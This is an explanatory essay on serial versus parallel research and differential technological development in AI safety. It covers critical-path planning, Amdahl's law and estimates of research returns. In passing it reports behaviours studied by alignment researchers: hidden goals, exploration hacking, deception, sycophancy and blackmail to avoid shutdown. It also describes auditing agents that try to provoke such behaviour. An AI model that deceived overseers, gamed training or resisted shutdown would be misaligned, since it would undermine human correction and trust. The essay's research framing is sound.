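# Serial and parallelisable research, and differential technological development, in AI safety

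## What serial and parallel research are, and what differential technological development means

Serial research consists of stages that must follow one another, so adding people cannot shorten it below a minimum time. Parallelisable research is work that people or machines can divide up and do at the same time. Differential technological development is the principle of speeding up technologies that reduce risk relative to those that increase it. These ideas appear together in the literature on long-term risks, especially those from advanced AI, because the people working on those risks have limited effort to devote before an unknown deadline.

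### Person-years and calendar years

A person-year is one person's work for one year. Ten people working for one year put in ten person-years, as does one person working for ten years. Calendar years measure elapsed time, which hiring more people does not increase.

In the discussion under *A note about differential technological development* (2022), a post by the AI alignment researcher Nate Soares, one reader asked what "serial time" meant. The answer was calendar years, as opposed to researcher-years. Another reader illustrated the difference with the usual example of pregnancy. Nine pregnant women put in nine woman-months of pregnancy in one month, but at the end of that month there is still no baby.

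Nine women can have nine babies in nine months, but the first baby won't arrive any sooner. More people can likewise multiply the output of a serial process without speeding up the first result. That is still useful for making cars, but mostly not for research, because a second copy of a theorem is worth almost nothing once someone has the first. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, starts from this difference: doubling every input to the production of ordinary goods at least doubles the output, since a factory can always do the same thing twice, but doubling the inputs to research carries no such guarantee. More researchers help only so far as they can split the research into different useful tasks, work on them at the same time, and combine the results.

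Testing a model on ten thousand questions easily meets those conditions. A proof doesn't meet them if its second step depends on what the first turns out to be, and adding more mathematicians won't change that. Much work is easy to divide, but the results are hard to combine. Forty people can each read a fortieth of a literature in a week, but none of them will have read all of it.

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord explains the serial case with a skyscraper, where builders need the structure of one storey before they can put up the next. He calls this property serial depth. A project's serial depth is most usefully measured as the calendar time taken by its longest chain of stages that must follow one another.

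Suppose a project has five tasks. Task A takes one person two years. Task B takes one person three years and can't begin until A is complete. Tasks C, D and E take one person a year each and can start at any time. The project contains eight person-years of work, and its serial depth is five years, the length of the chain from A to B. One person needs eight years to finish. Two people need five, since one can do A and B while the other does C, D and E with two years to spare. If the tasks can't be split any further, adding more people saves no more time.

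In general, if $W$ is the total work in person-years, $D$ the serial depth and $N$ the number of researchers, the calendar time $T$ that the project takes satisfies

$$T \ge \max\left(D, \frac{W}{N}\right)$$

Hiring more people shrinks the second term but not the first. The formula gives only a minimum time, and real projects take longer because people have to learn the subject, coordinate and redo work.

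It also assumes that someone has a list of the tasks, which a builder has but a researcher usually doesn't. So the serial depth of a research problem is always an estimate, and it can change if a better instrument shortens stage A or someone finds a way to reach B without A.

The deadline is the date by which the safety work must be complete, usually the arrival of AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Two people can finish the five-task project in time if the deadline is six years away. If it is four years away, no budget is large enough, and the only remedies are to have started sooner, to push the deadline back, or to find a shorter chain of tasks. More money can help a programme meet its deadline if all it lacks is person-years.

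The serial depth of real safety research is an open question. Ord thinks serial depth gives some reason to start early, but he is less certain of this than of any other consideration he lists about timing, and he notes that examples from the business literature run to a couple of years at most. Soares uses chains of 25 years in his toy model of alignment research. If the depth is two years, the distinction between serial and parallel work makes little practical difference until the deadline is close, but at 25 years it may determine nearly every practical choice.

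### AGI, alignment research and capabilities research

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, whatever its effect on safety.

Writers use "aligned" in different senses. It can mean that a system obeys its user. Under an early definition by Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein, quoted by the scientist Michael Nielsen in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), a smarter-than-human system is aligned if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. A system that faithfully carries out a malicious user's plans is aligned in the first sense but not the second.

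According to *Differential intellectual progress*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers, a safe AGI requires progress in both alignment and capabilities, while capabilities work alone might produce an unsafe one. Capabilities research therefore brings both outcomes nearer, but the unsafe one has fewer requirements left to meet.

### Bostrom's statement of 2002

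The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks* (2002). The paper is about existential risks, which he defined as dangers that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. He judged that the greatest of these risks over the next couple of centuries come from advanced technology.

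His argument starts from the weakness of bans. If a technology is feasible and there is a lot of money in it, Bostrom thinks it is probably impossible to keep everyone from developing it, at least in a world with many independent powers and limited surveillance, and at least where the technology needs no rare materials or large factories. Sometimes a leaky ban is good enough. Governments can restrict ozone-destroying chemicals, and a few cheats will not undo the benefit. With a destructive nanobot, a microscopic robot that copies itself in the natural environment, a single breach could be the end. (This was no passing example in 2002. Bostrom put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first in his rough ranking of the ways humanity might go extinct suddenly.)

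He thinks people can influence how fast various technologies arrive and perhaps their order. He therefore recommends that people try to delay the dangerous ones and bring the beneficial ones into use sooner, especially any that make other technologies less hazardous.

Nielsen observes that people often shorten this to something like a preference for defensive over offensive technology. The short version omits that Bostrom wants people to delay dangerous technologies as well as build protective ones. It also omits the order in which technologies arrive, which matters most in his examples. For nanotechnology, he wants defence systems in place before many independent powers can get offensive capabilities, because once many people share a technology it is extremely hard to stop it spreading further. For biotechnology, he wants to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and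 diagnostics, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible. He considers a development that helps attack and defence equally to be neutral for security, unless a country "we identify as responsible" makes it first, in which case the lead is an advantage.

Bostrom's list of technologies to speed up included superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than people. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that having it early would help against other risks, for instance by shortening the period in which dangerous nanobots exist without adequate defences. Nielsen suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as differential technological development. He wonders how much the classification depends on which risk people are discussing at the time, which was nanotechnology around 2002 and is AI today. The principle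 has never had an agreed test for which technologies to speed up and which to slow down, and several later objections to it start from this problem.

### What the principle was an alternative to

According to *Differential progress*, a reference entry on the EA Forum (a discussion site for the effective altruism movement), Bostrom offered his principle as an alternative to the view that existential risk calls for slowing all technological progress. Technology can raise or lower that risk, so it makes sense to treat different technologies differently.

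That is a fair reading, though the wording is the forum's. When Bostrom defines the term, the rival policy he has in mind is the ban. His case against giving up technology altogether comes earlier in the paper and rests on his definition of existential risk. Under that definition, a civilisation that never developed advanced technology would already have suffered an existential disaster, which he labels "technological arrest", because it would have lost most of its potential. Developing technology is therefore the only option with any chance of avoiding such a disaster. The argument depends heavily on the definition, so a reader who cares about people surviving, and much less about what humanity might become, has less reason to accept it.

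Bostrom later gave a second reason, which does not depend on that definition. *Differential technological development*, a 2020 forum post, quotes the technological completion conjecture from his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The conjecture is that unless research and development effectively stop, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Steering technology can still be worthwhile if this is true, because people may be able to influence the order in which technologies arrive. A vaccine is far more useful if it exists before the engineered virus than if it comes after.

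### How the term widened

Bostrom's phrase covers technologies. In 2012, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that a good outcome from very rapid progress in AI would also depend on solving problems in decision theory (the theory of rational choice) and value theory before the first such AI exists. A result in decision theory is not a technology in the ordinary sense, so they proposed "differential intellectual progress", which means putting risk-reducing intellectual progress ahead of the risk-increasing kind. They treated Bostrom's principle as a special case of it. For AI, they recommended that work on the scientific, philosophical and technological problems of safety should outpace work on capability.

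The wider term also covers claims that the original does not, because the original only ranks technologies against one another. The essayist Brian Tomasik used the wider term to suggest, tentatively, speeding up the social sciences and cosmopolitanism relative to technology in general. He thinks, with caveats, that technology as a whole increases risk on average.

Some writers then dropped the middle word and spoke of "differential progress", mostly without explaining whether they meant anything different. Michael Aird tried to clarify the terms in a 2020 post for the research group Convergence Analysis. He proposed defining differential progress as prioritising risk-reducing developments of any kind over risk-increasing ones, and arranged the three terms as nested sets.

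Differential technological development is the narrowest of the three nested concepts. Aird uses "technology" here in its narrow sense, which includes a vaccine but excludes a philosophical insight or a political reform. Differential intellectual progress also covers ideas and understanding, and differential progress adds lasting changes that are not mainly matters of knowledge. In Aird's example, inventing democracy was intellectual progress, but its adoption by people who already know about it is a political development and counts only as differential progress. He also mentions pacifism and emotional stability as possible developments to speed up, and nationalism and egoism as possible developments to slow. He puts economic growth on both lists because its effect on risk is disputed. In reply to a commenter, Aird agreed that the border between ideas and their application is fuzzy.

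He uses "progress" neutrally to mean any fairly lasting change, good or bad, and would have preferred "development" if "progress" had not already caught on. He also warns that differential progress is not the same as doing good. Handing out bednets against malaria may be excellent for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk, while delaying a very slightly risky technology that would make millions of people better off counts as differential progress but may still be a mistake.

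Bostrom's own usage has since blurred the distinctions between the three terms. According to the EA Forum, by 2009 he was using "technology" to cover methods, techniques and principles of institution design, and by 2019 ideologies and memes as well. On that reading, the narrowest term covers about as much as the widest, so two people who both endorse "differential technological development" may disagree about whether it applies to a theorem or a treaty. In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues used a fourth variant, shortening "technological" to "technology", and examined when the idea might be workable in practice.

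### Where the ideas meet

Applying any of these versions of the principle involves comparing how much a project adds to safety with how much it adds to danger. If safety needs more serial work than capabilities do, that comparison is incomplete, because the calendar time left before the deadline matters as well as the amount of safety work. In the five-task project, someone who completes C, D and E but in doing so moves the deadline from six years to four has contributed three person-years of safety work and made success impossible.

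People disagree about whether safety research is the more serial of the two. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013) claims that it is, but a reply in the forum thread *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research* cites the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as someone who appears to reject the claim.

The answer affects decisions that people already have to make. The head of a research programme has to work out which parts of it are long chains of steps that must be done in order and which are just large, and so whether hiring another person would finish the work sooner or only get more of it done. AI systems that do research could change that calculation, since copying software is quicker than training a scientist. Somebody also has to choose what to start this year and what can wait, without knowing the deadline.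 A foundation or a government has to decide which technologies to speed up and which to hold back. A researcher may have to decide whether to accept an offer to work on something that makes models both safer and more capable. Anyone with a say over economic growth or general research funding has to judge whether speeding everything up together makes a catastrophe more or less likely.

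## How to divide a research programme into parallel and serial parts

Project planners call the chain of tasks that sets a project's serial depth its critical path, because a delay anywhere along it delays the whole project. Planners can find the critical path for developing a theory of minds the same way as for building a bridge, but the estimates are much less accurate.

1. List the results the programme needs, and write each one as something a person could finish. "Study deception" has no end point, so nobody can tell what is waiting for it. "A test that catches nine hidden goals out of ten" has one.
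2. Mark which results depend on which. Ask whether a competent person could start on this result tomorrow with the other one still missing. Researchers like to have more in hand than they strictly need, and every comfort they list as a requirement makes the chain look longer than it is.
3. Estimate the shortest calendar time for each result, supposing that as many people work on it as can usefully do so.
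4. Work forward from the results that depend on nothing until every result has an earliest finishing date.

If result $i$ takes at least $d_i$ years, and $P_i$ is the set of results it depends on, its earliest finish $E_i$ is

$$E_i = d_i + \max_{j \in P_i} E_j$$

where the maximum counts as zero if the result depends on nothing. The largest $E_i$ in the programme is its serial depth, and the chain that produces this number is the critical path.

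A hypothetical research programme aims to show that a training method doesn't leave a model with a hidden goal, meaning one it pursues while seeming to pursue another.

| Result | Shortest time | Depends on | Earliest finish | Latest harmless start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. A definition of "hidden goal" precise enough to test | 2 years | nothing | year 2 | year 0 |
| B. A set of models with hidden goals planted on purpose | 1 year | A | year 3 | year 4 |
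| C. A tool that reads goals from a model's internal workings | 3 years | A | year 5 | year 2 |
| D. A trial of the tool on the planted models | 1 year | B and C | year 6 | year 5 |
| E. A survey of misbehaviour in existing models | 1 year | nothing | year 1 | year 5 |
| F. An argument that the trial's result carries over to larger models | 2 years | D and E | year 8 | year 6 |

The critical path runs through A, C, D and F and takes eight years. The survey might well need more person-years than everything else combined, but it has five years to spare, so doubling its staff won't make the programme finish sooner.

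Now suppose the toolmakers find they can begin with a rough definition and correct it later. C can then start before A is finished, so the trial can start in year 3 and the programme finishes in year 6, two years earlier, with no new hires.

A planner can also shorten a stage that nobody can divide. In *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, a forum thread collecting ideas on the problem, Brendan Long suggests taking every other task off the one researcher who matters, down to cooking her meals and mowing her lawn. If the only person able to build tool C spends 60% of her working time on it, freeing the rest could cut three years to a little under two. (That assumes that insight arrives in proportion to hours worked, which it may not.)

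UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a similar procedure. Its alignment team starts from a proposed alignment method and sketches a safety case for it, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe. The sketch has gaps where nobody yet has the evidence, and the team looks for researchers elsewhere to fill many of them at the same time. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) gives examples from the team's work. They include debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge, and the prevention of exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain behaviour during training so that training can't reinforce it.

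A safety case shows which claims support which, but the work doesn't always have to follow that order. If the main claim rests on an unproved lemma, people can still test the main claim today by assuming the lemma. A planner who treats every logical dependency as a scheduling dependency will plan a longer serial chain than necessary. Mapping the problem also takes time. UK AISI describes its focus as foundational work to decompose the problem, followed by directing resources to the mapped parts, so the decomposition is an early stage on the critical path.

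### Amdahl's law and Soares's toy model

Amdahl's law comes from computing, where it gives the most that extra processors can speed up a program. For research it reads

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + \dfrac{p}{N}}$$

Here $S$ is the speed-up, the time one worker would need divided by the time $N$ workers need. The share of the work that people can divide among themselves is $p$, measured in one worker's time, and the rest is $1-p$. As $N$ grows, $p/N$ shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches $1/(1-p)$. If $p$ is 0.9, ten workers finish 5.3 times as fast as one and a hundred finish 9.2 times as fast, but the speed-up stays below ten however many workers there are.

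Nate Soares's toy model in *A note about differential technological development* has that same 90% share. Aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 come in pieces of five years each, which 180 people could complete in five years. The other 100 come in four pieces of 25 years each, none of which can be finished faster. One person would need 1,000 years to do all the work, so Amdahl's limit of a tenfold speed-up gives a minimum of 100 years.

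The programme in the toy model could take less than 100 years, though. Amdahl's law treats the whole indivisible share as a single line of work, but four people could each take one 25-year piece. The minimum time depends on whether some pieces must be finished before others can start, which we can't tell from the 10% figure.

| How the four 25-year pieces depend on one another | Minimum time | Fewest people who can achieve it |
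|---|---|---|
| None waits for another | 25 years | 40 |
| Two run side by side, then the other two | 50 years | 20 |
| Each waits for the one before | 100 years | 10 |

The staff numbers follow from the length of the pieces. One person can complete five of the 180 five-year pieces in 25 years, so 36 people do those while four others do the long ones. In the last row, nine people complete the short pieces during the century that the tenth line of work takes.

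The minimum equals Amdahl's limit only in that last row. Even there, the law overestimates how long small teams need. Its estimate for ten people is 190 years, because it assumes that nine of them sit idle while the tenth does the serial part. For very large teams, it underestimates how long the parallel work takes. By its formula, 1,800 faultless researchers would finish the 900 person-years in six months, but the pieces take five years however many people work on them.

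Soares thinks the divisible part would more realistically take 1,800 people ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. The field would pay for 18,000 person-years to get 900 of useful work. A field with enough money can accept this when the pieces are independent, because someone else's correct result makes up for the wrong one. When each stage depends on the one before, a wrong result also delays the programme, because the next stage either waits for the correction or builds on the mistake.

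In his illustration, AGI is 26 years away, so losing two years is fatal because it leaves too little time for the 25-year pieces. This works only if all four of those pieces run in parallel, since doing even two in sequence would take 50 years. One reader in the thread noticed that the 25-year pieces are therefore parallelisable too, and suggested speaking of more and less parallelisable work, which seems right. Neither kind of piece in the model can be divided, and the long ones take five times as long as the short ones. Whether a piece can be finished depends on how its length compares with the time remaining, so someone with four years left couldn't finish the five-year "parallelisable" pieces either.

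Soares invented the numbers, and he says his real view of the field is more complicated. The numbers aren't evidence that alignment contains a 25-year piece.

### Telling the two kinds of work apart

Soares's rule of thumb is that research is easier to divide the closer it is to observing how existing systems behave, because many people can make observations at once, and more serial the more it depends on having the right concepts or theory. His clearest parallel case is what he calls "AI psychologizing". Given comprehensible minds and good tools for seeing inside them, enough people could work out what such a mind is thinking and how, though he doubts that the field will get that far. His clearest serial case is developing a theoretical understanding of minds and optimisation. He places much current work between the two.

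Soares bases his view that concepts take so long on the history of mathematics and physics. As he reads it, technical fields often develop around framings that are subtly wrong. A new generation learns the flawed theory, which gives it enough technique to see the remaining confusions while it is still young enough to find a different way of looking at the problem. This generation can't start learning the theory until it exists, and then needs years to grow up with it. If alignment needs three such rounds, a five-year rush won't produce them, however large the field is, and Soares thinks even 25 years would be fast.

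This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Soares names analysis, metamathematics and quantum physics as examples. Quantum physics fits fairly well, since 25 years passed between Planck's first quantum hypothesis in 1900 and Heisenberg's matrix mechanics in 1925. But he chose fields known for their upheavals and doesn't count the fields that replaced a bad framing within a few years. A fresh mind also doesn't have to be young. A trained physicist who moves into alignment has technical skill but hasn't spent a decade with the field's existing ideas. If such people can do the reframing, each round might take much less than a generation.

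Work on a result can probably be done in parallel if a stranger could produce the result from written instructions and another stranger could check it, but stages probably have to be done in sequence when the result of one determines what the next will be about.

*Can we safely automate alignment research* makes a related distinction between research that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods and what it calls "conceptual alignment research". Formal methods belong to the first group, which is a useful reminder that some theory can be done in parallel. Once somebody has stated a conjecture precisely, ten mathematicians can try ten different approaches to it. Much of the delay comes earlier, while nobody knows what the conjecture should be.

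Work can also change from one kind to the other. Luke Muehlhauser described the usual direction in *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* (2013), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. For example, philosophers argued for centuries about how anyone could learn what causes what. In the 1990s Judea Pearl and others showed mathematically that data can sometimes reveal causes without an experiment, and engineers then wrote software that does this in seconds.

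Muehlhauser thinks people are fairly good at turning mathematics into engineering but much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics without leaving something out. His example is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical recipe for learning from any data. Some sophisticated thinkers have taken it for a complete solution to the problem of induction, but he thinks it isn't one, for subtle reasons. Such an omission is a problem for a research plan because the stage looks complete and researchers move on to the next one.

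### The marks applied to current alignment work

UK AISI lists the research areas of its Alignment Project, a funding programme, roughly from most theoretical to most empirical. A planner could use that order as a first guess at which areas are most serial, though only a rough one, since most agendas contain both kinds of work.

Auditing the behaviour of current models is one of the most parallelisable kinds of alignment research. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, describes the method in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). An AI agent receives a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to get the model under test to misbehave. Another model then judges the transcript. A thousand scenarios can run at once. Fixing the faults that the audits find is slower, because the developers have to change the training, produce a new model and audit it. According to Leike, Anthropic's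 models became much more aligned between May and November 2025. The company released models in May, September and November of that year. More auditors would have found more faults in each round of auditing and retraining without making the rounds shorter.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes, has both serial and parallel parts. A commenter on Soares's post argued that some of the work has to happen in order, such as finding out how best to interpret transformers (the design behind today's language models) and how to formalise the subject. Once a method exists, people can divide up its use, with one group examining how a model represents deception and another how it plans. Soares's army of AI psychologists belongs to this later stage. A proposal for interpretability research therefore has to be split into these two stages before anyone can place it on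 a critical path, because inventing a method takes a long time and can use only a few people, while applying it takes less time and can use many.

Model organisms are models that researchers train to have a known flaw. Different teams can build different ones, and because the researchers planted the flaw, they know what a successful repair looks like. Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, wants to use them next on the problem that worries him most, training models to pursue goals in the world over long periods. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), he says that developers have barely met this problem in practice, but that researchers can probably just about study it with model organisms. This would remove a dependency from the critical path, because the work would no longer have to wait for the dangerous model. Researchers would still need to find out whether a repair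 that works on a planted flaw also works on one that arose by itself. That question is serial, and building more organisms of the same sort can't settle it.

Scalable oversight aims to let people supervise systems that are smarter than they are. Much of it is now measurable. Leike mentions a score for how much of the gap between a weak supervisor's performance and a strong model's potential a method recovers. Separate teams can use a score like that to compare the methods they try. But he reports that his team made little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", which have no clear-cut right or wrong answers, despite focusing its oversight research on them for much of 2025. The team has a guess about the cause but doesn't really know. When researchers work on a problem for a long time with little progress and can't say why, they may well be missing a concept, in which case Soares's mark for serial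 work applies.

### When nobody knows the dependencies

A commenter on Soares's post objected that putting serial work first assumes that whoever assigns researchers is all-knowing. The commenter thought that a lot of work that proved to be part of the serial bottleneck had looked parallelisable beforehand, and that knowing where to send people may depend on the results of parallel work.

Suppose a programme has three candidate routes to a missing concept. Each takes ten years to explore, exactly one works, and nobody has any idea which. Trying them one after another takes 20 years on average and 30 at worst, while trying all three at once takes ten. Parallel staff are therefore most useful when the planners don't know which route will work, even if the work within each route is entirely serial. They still can't get the time below ten years, which is the length of the critical path.

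A wrong estimate of how long a result will take can also change the critical path. If the planted models in the earlier example take four years to build instead of one, they replace the goal-reading tool on the critical path, and the programme takes nine years. It is worth recalculating the critical path with a pessimistic figure for each result in turn, because any result that never appears on it can safely start later.

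The commenter added that institutions may not put enough people on the divisible work in time, in which case the programme would fail even if all its serial work were complete. Soares's claim that serial labour is the bottleneck assumes that institutions will provide enough people. That is a large assumption, because the divisible part is 90% of the labour in his model.

### Whether alignment has become engineering

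A second objection in the same thread is that Soares's examples all come from mathematics and theory, which are almost uniquely serial among human activities, whereas engineering divides far better, as the speed-up of technology in wartime shows. Wartime is weaker evidence than it seems, because governments at war also spend more and tolerate more risk, either of which would speed up technology without any better division of labour. Engineering also has serial stages. Epoch AI points out that a training run consists partly of computations that must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't make each one faster.

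Still, the objection has force. If alignment is mostly an engineering problem, a late surge of people and money could do most of it.

Someone replying on Soares's side accepts the point about engineering but denies that alignment has reached that stage. They write that, at least on realistic research paths, "we have no idea what would be involved in doing it even in principle", and cite Muehlhauser's piece for the stages still to come. They add that once someone has invented the framework, the field could probably use an enormous amount of engineering talent in parallel.

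That description is out of date for the models of 2025 and 2026. Leike reports that simple interventions are very effective at steering models towards aligned behaviour. Anthropic added some training examples and new training tasks to stop agentic misalignment, where a model working on its own does things like blackmailing people to avoid shutdown. The measured rate fell to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. This was Anthropic's own measurement, as of January 2026, and Leike calls automated auditing very imperfect. Even so, a team is doing engineering when it has a number to improve and knows roughly which changes will improve it.

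*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) gives stronger evidence that such work divides. AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten common failures, one at a time, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions). The best methods they found significantly reduced the targeted failure. The improvement carried over to a benchmark the agents hadn't worked on, to audits over longer conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times as large. Giving the agents human-written ideas to start from didn't help. Separate workers can attack these ten problems without guidance from an experienced researcher, so this work is very different from that of Soares's mountain-top theorist.

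The main limit on this, though, is that the failures were well characterised, as the title says, so someone had already named them and found a way to measure them. Fixing ten failures separately also doesn't show that the ten repairs would work together in one model.

The reply is much stronger for systems more capable than people. Both Anthropic researchers say that this problem is unsolved, for much the same reason. Today people can read what a model did and judge it, and the present cycle of testing and repair relies on that ground truth. Hubinger says they have no way of getting it for a model whose actions they can't follow. He thinks it is still very possible that alignment is as hard as the Apollo programme and that the problems met so far have been the easy versions. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) adds that alignment research includes important tasks that are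 hard to supervise, so a body of results could look convincing but contain serious errors nobody has noticed. That would undermine division of labour in particular, because a coordinator has to check the pieces to assemble them safely.

"No idea even in principle" is probably too strong even here, since Hubinger can list about ten directions he considers on the path to solving the hard parts. But such a list is far from a specification that an engineering firm could bid on. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), which explicitly reports intuitions, reaches the compatible view that models have become more aligned on several measures as they became more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

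So the answer depends on which result ends the critical path, and Leike and Hubinger differ somewhat on this. Leike argues that people only have to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. He expects to get there through a series of small improvements to existing models. On that plan, most of the work left for people is engineering. Hubinger supports the plan but thinks people should still work on the hard parts now. Making the automated researcher trustworthy may already require solving some of them, which would put them on Leike's critical path too. And if developers are in a race when the automated researcher arrives, it may not have enough time to solve the rest.

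## How much extra researchers speed the work up

The critical path sets the shortest time a programme could take. Most programmes have too few people to get near it, and their planners need to know how much sooner the work would finish if they hired more. Growth economists have an equation for this, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to model the productivity of whole economies. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as

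$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta} I^{\lambda}$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology or knowledge, so the left-hand side is its growth rate. $I$ is the research input, such as the number of researchers, and $\theta$ is a constant. A positive $\beta$ means progress gets harder as the field advances. The parallelisation exponent, $\lambda$, determines how much adding researchers speeds up progress. At any given level of knowledge, the rate of progress is proportional to $I^\lambda$.

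| λ | Rate of progress with four times the researchers | Researchers needed to double the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 times | 2 times as many |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times as many |
| 0.25 | 1.4 times | 16 times as many |

The exponent λ also gives the newest researcher's contribution as a fraction of the average researcher's, so if λ is 0.25, the newest adds a quarter as much as the average.

For a programme with a fixed goal, λ matters more than β. With a constant number of researchers, the time needed to get from $A_1$ to $A_2$ is

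$$T = \frac{A_2^{\beta} - A_1^{\beta}}{\beta\,\theta\, I^{\lambda}}$$

Staffing affects $T$ only through $I^\lambda$, so quadrupling the staff divides $T$ by $4^\lambda$, no matter how quickly the problems get harder. With four times the staff, a ten-year job takes five years if λ is 0.5 and about seven if λ is 0.25.

For any λ above zero, the equation implies that enough researchers could finish the work in an arbitrarily short time, which is impossible if some stages have to wait for others. (In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Trammell argues that the tools available at a given time limit how much research effort is useful.) A planner should therefore calculate both $T$ and the serial depth, and use the larger as the estimate.

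### Why nobody knows the value of λ

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) report in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This could be because researchers get in one another's way (a low λ) or because chips have become harder to improve (a high β), and the history alone doesn't show which.

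When research effort and technology both grow at steady rates, only the ratio of λ to β can be estimated from their growth rates. In the United States between 1948 and 2014, research input grew by 5.15% a year and productivity by 1.41%. A λ of 1 with a β of 3.65 fits those averages, and so does a λ of 0.25 with a β of 0.91. Departures from steady growth could in principle make it possible to estimate λ and β separately, but research input and productivity have a correlation of 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that the 67 years of data are therefore equivalent to about three data points. When they fitted the equation, they couldn't rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that the number of researchers makes no difference.

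The analysis worked better for Stockfish, a chess program. Its developers tested changes on a shared platform, and the number of tests varied enough between 2013 and 2024 to give a usable estimate. However, the estimate uses the number of tests as its measure of research input, and a test takes very little of a person's time. Developers may also run more tests when a line of work looks promising, which would distort the result.

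Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, instead averaged the published estimates. Other papers assume a value. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) takes its value from Bloom and colleagues, who assume a different value in their own central estimate for the American economy.

| Source | λ | Where it comes from | Effect of four times the input |
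|---|---|---|---|
| Sequeira and Neves | about 0.2 | average of published estimates | 1.3 times the rate |
| Erdil and colleagues, chess | 0.39, standard error 0.08 | fitted to Stockfish | 1.7 times |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | 0.75 | assumed | 2.8 times |
| Bloom and colleagues, central estimate | 1 | assumed | 4 times |
| Erdil and colleagues, US productivity | 1.33, standard error 0.82 | fitted to 1948–2014 | 6.3 times |

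The λ of 0.2 is probably too low for a question about hiring. Sequeira and Neves found some publication bias, and the estimates tend to be higher when studies measure research effort by labour. A value of 0.2 would also imply, oddly, that a thousand researchers make progress only four times as fast as one. Even 0.4 gives a factor of just 16, and one participant in a debate about AI forecasts found it hard to believe that a thousand people at OpenAI achieve no more than one average colleague working 16 times as fast. That is a fair objection to using 0.4 all the way from one person to a thousand, but λ might still be 0.4 when a field grows from one thousand people to two thousand.

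Recent models of AI progress haven't settled the value of λ. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) requires only that λ be at most 1, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the same exponent on research effort. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), good estimates for frontier AI are hard to get, and the work by Erdil and colleagues is the most detailed study of returns to software research so far. For alignment, a planner could reasonably try values of λ from 0.2 to 0.75. Over that range, quadrupling the staff cuts a ten-year job to between about three and a half and seven and a half years.

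An experiment could narrow this down by having groups of different sizes work on the same problem, from the same starting point, for the same period. The problem would be equally hard for every group, so differences in progress must come from group size. Trammell suggests doing this with AI agents and a well-defined task, such as making a small language model train more efficiently.

### Brooks's law

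Fred Brooks managed the development of OS/360, an IBM operating system, and added programmers when it fell behind schedule. He later concluded that adding them had delayed it further. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) he wrote that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", which is now called Brooks's law, though he also called it an outrageous oversimplification.

Newcomers have to learn the project from people who would otherwise be working on it. They also increase the number of pairs who may need to talk, which is $n(n-1)/2$ for a team of $n$. Growing a team from ten people to fifty raises that number from 45 to 1,225.

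Suppose ten programmers have 30 person-months of work left, which will take them three months. Their manager adds five people, each of whom produces nothing for two months and takes up half of one veteran's time while learning. The team completes 15 person-months of work in those two months instead of 20, and another 15 in the third month, when all fifteen people are productive, so it still finishes in three months. The recruits would have delayed the project if 20 person-months had been left, and saved a month if 60 had been left.

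So the law is mostly about when people join. If a newcomer to alignment needs two years of training instead of two months, then by the same arithmetic, the break-even point for joining is three years before the work would otherwise finish.

Studies of open-source software disagree about the effect of team size over a project's whole life. In *Big Data = Big Insights?* (2022), Gote and his co-authors related several measures of productivity to team size, using what they believed to be the largest curated set of projects for this purpose from the code-sharing site GitHub. Individual productivity consistently fell as teams grew, according to the summary of their results in *Oops!... I did it again* (2025). *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016) instead argues that total output rises more than in proportion to the number of contributors.

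Sampling may explain some of the disagreement. One pessimistic study used 58 projects with more than 30,000 developers in total, while the 2016 paper sampled projects at random, and most GitHub projects are small. According to *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024), another optimistic study covered only projects with fewer than 20 contributors. A third or fourth contributor may well help the others more than a three-hundredth does. But successful projects also attract contributors, which may account for some of the apparent benefit of size.

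A larger team can get more done even if each person produces less. With a λ of 0.5, quadrupling a team halves what each person produces and doubles the total. Brooks's law in its strict form is the stronger claim that total output falls for a while.

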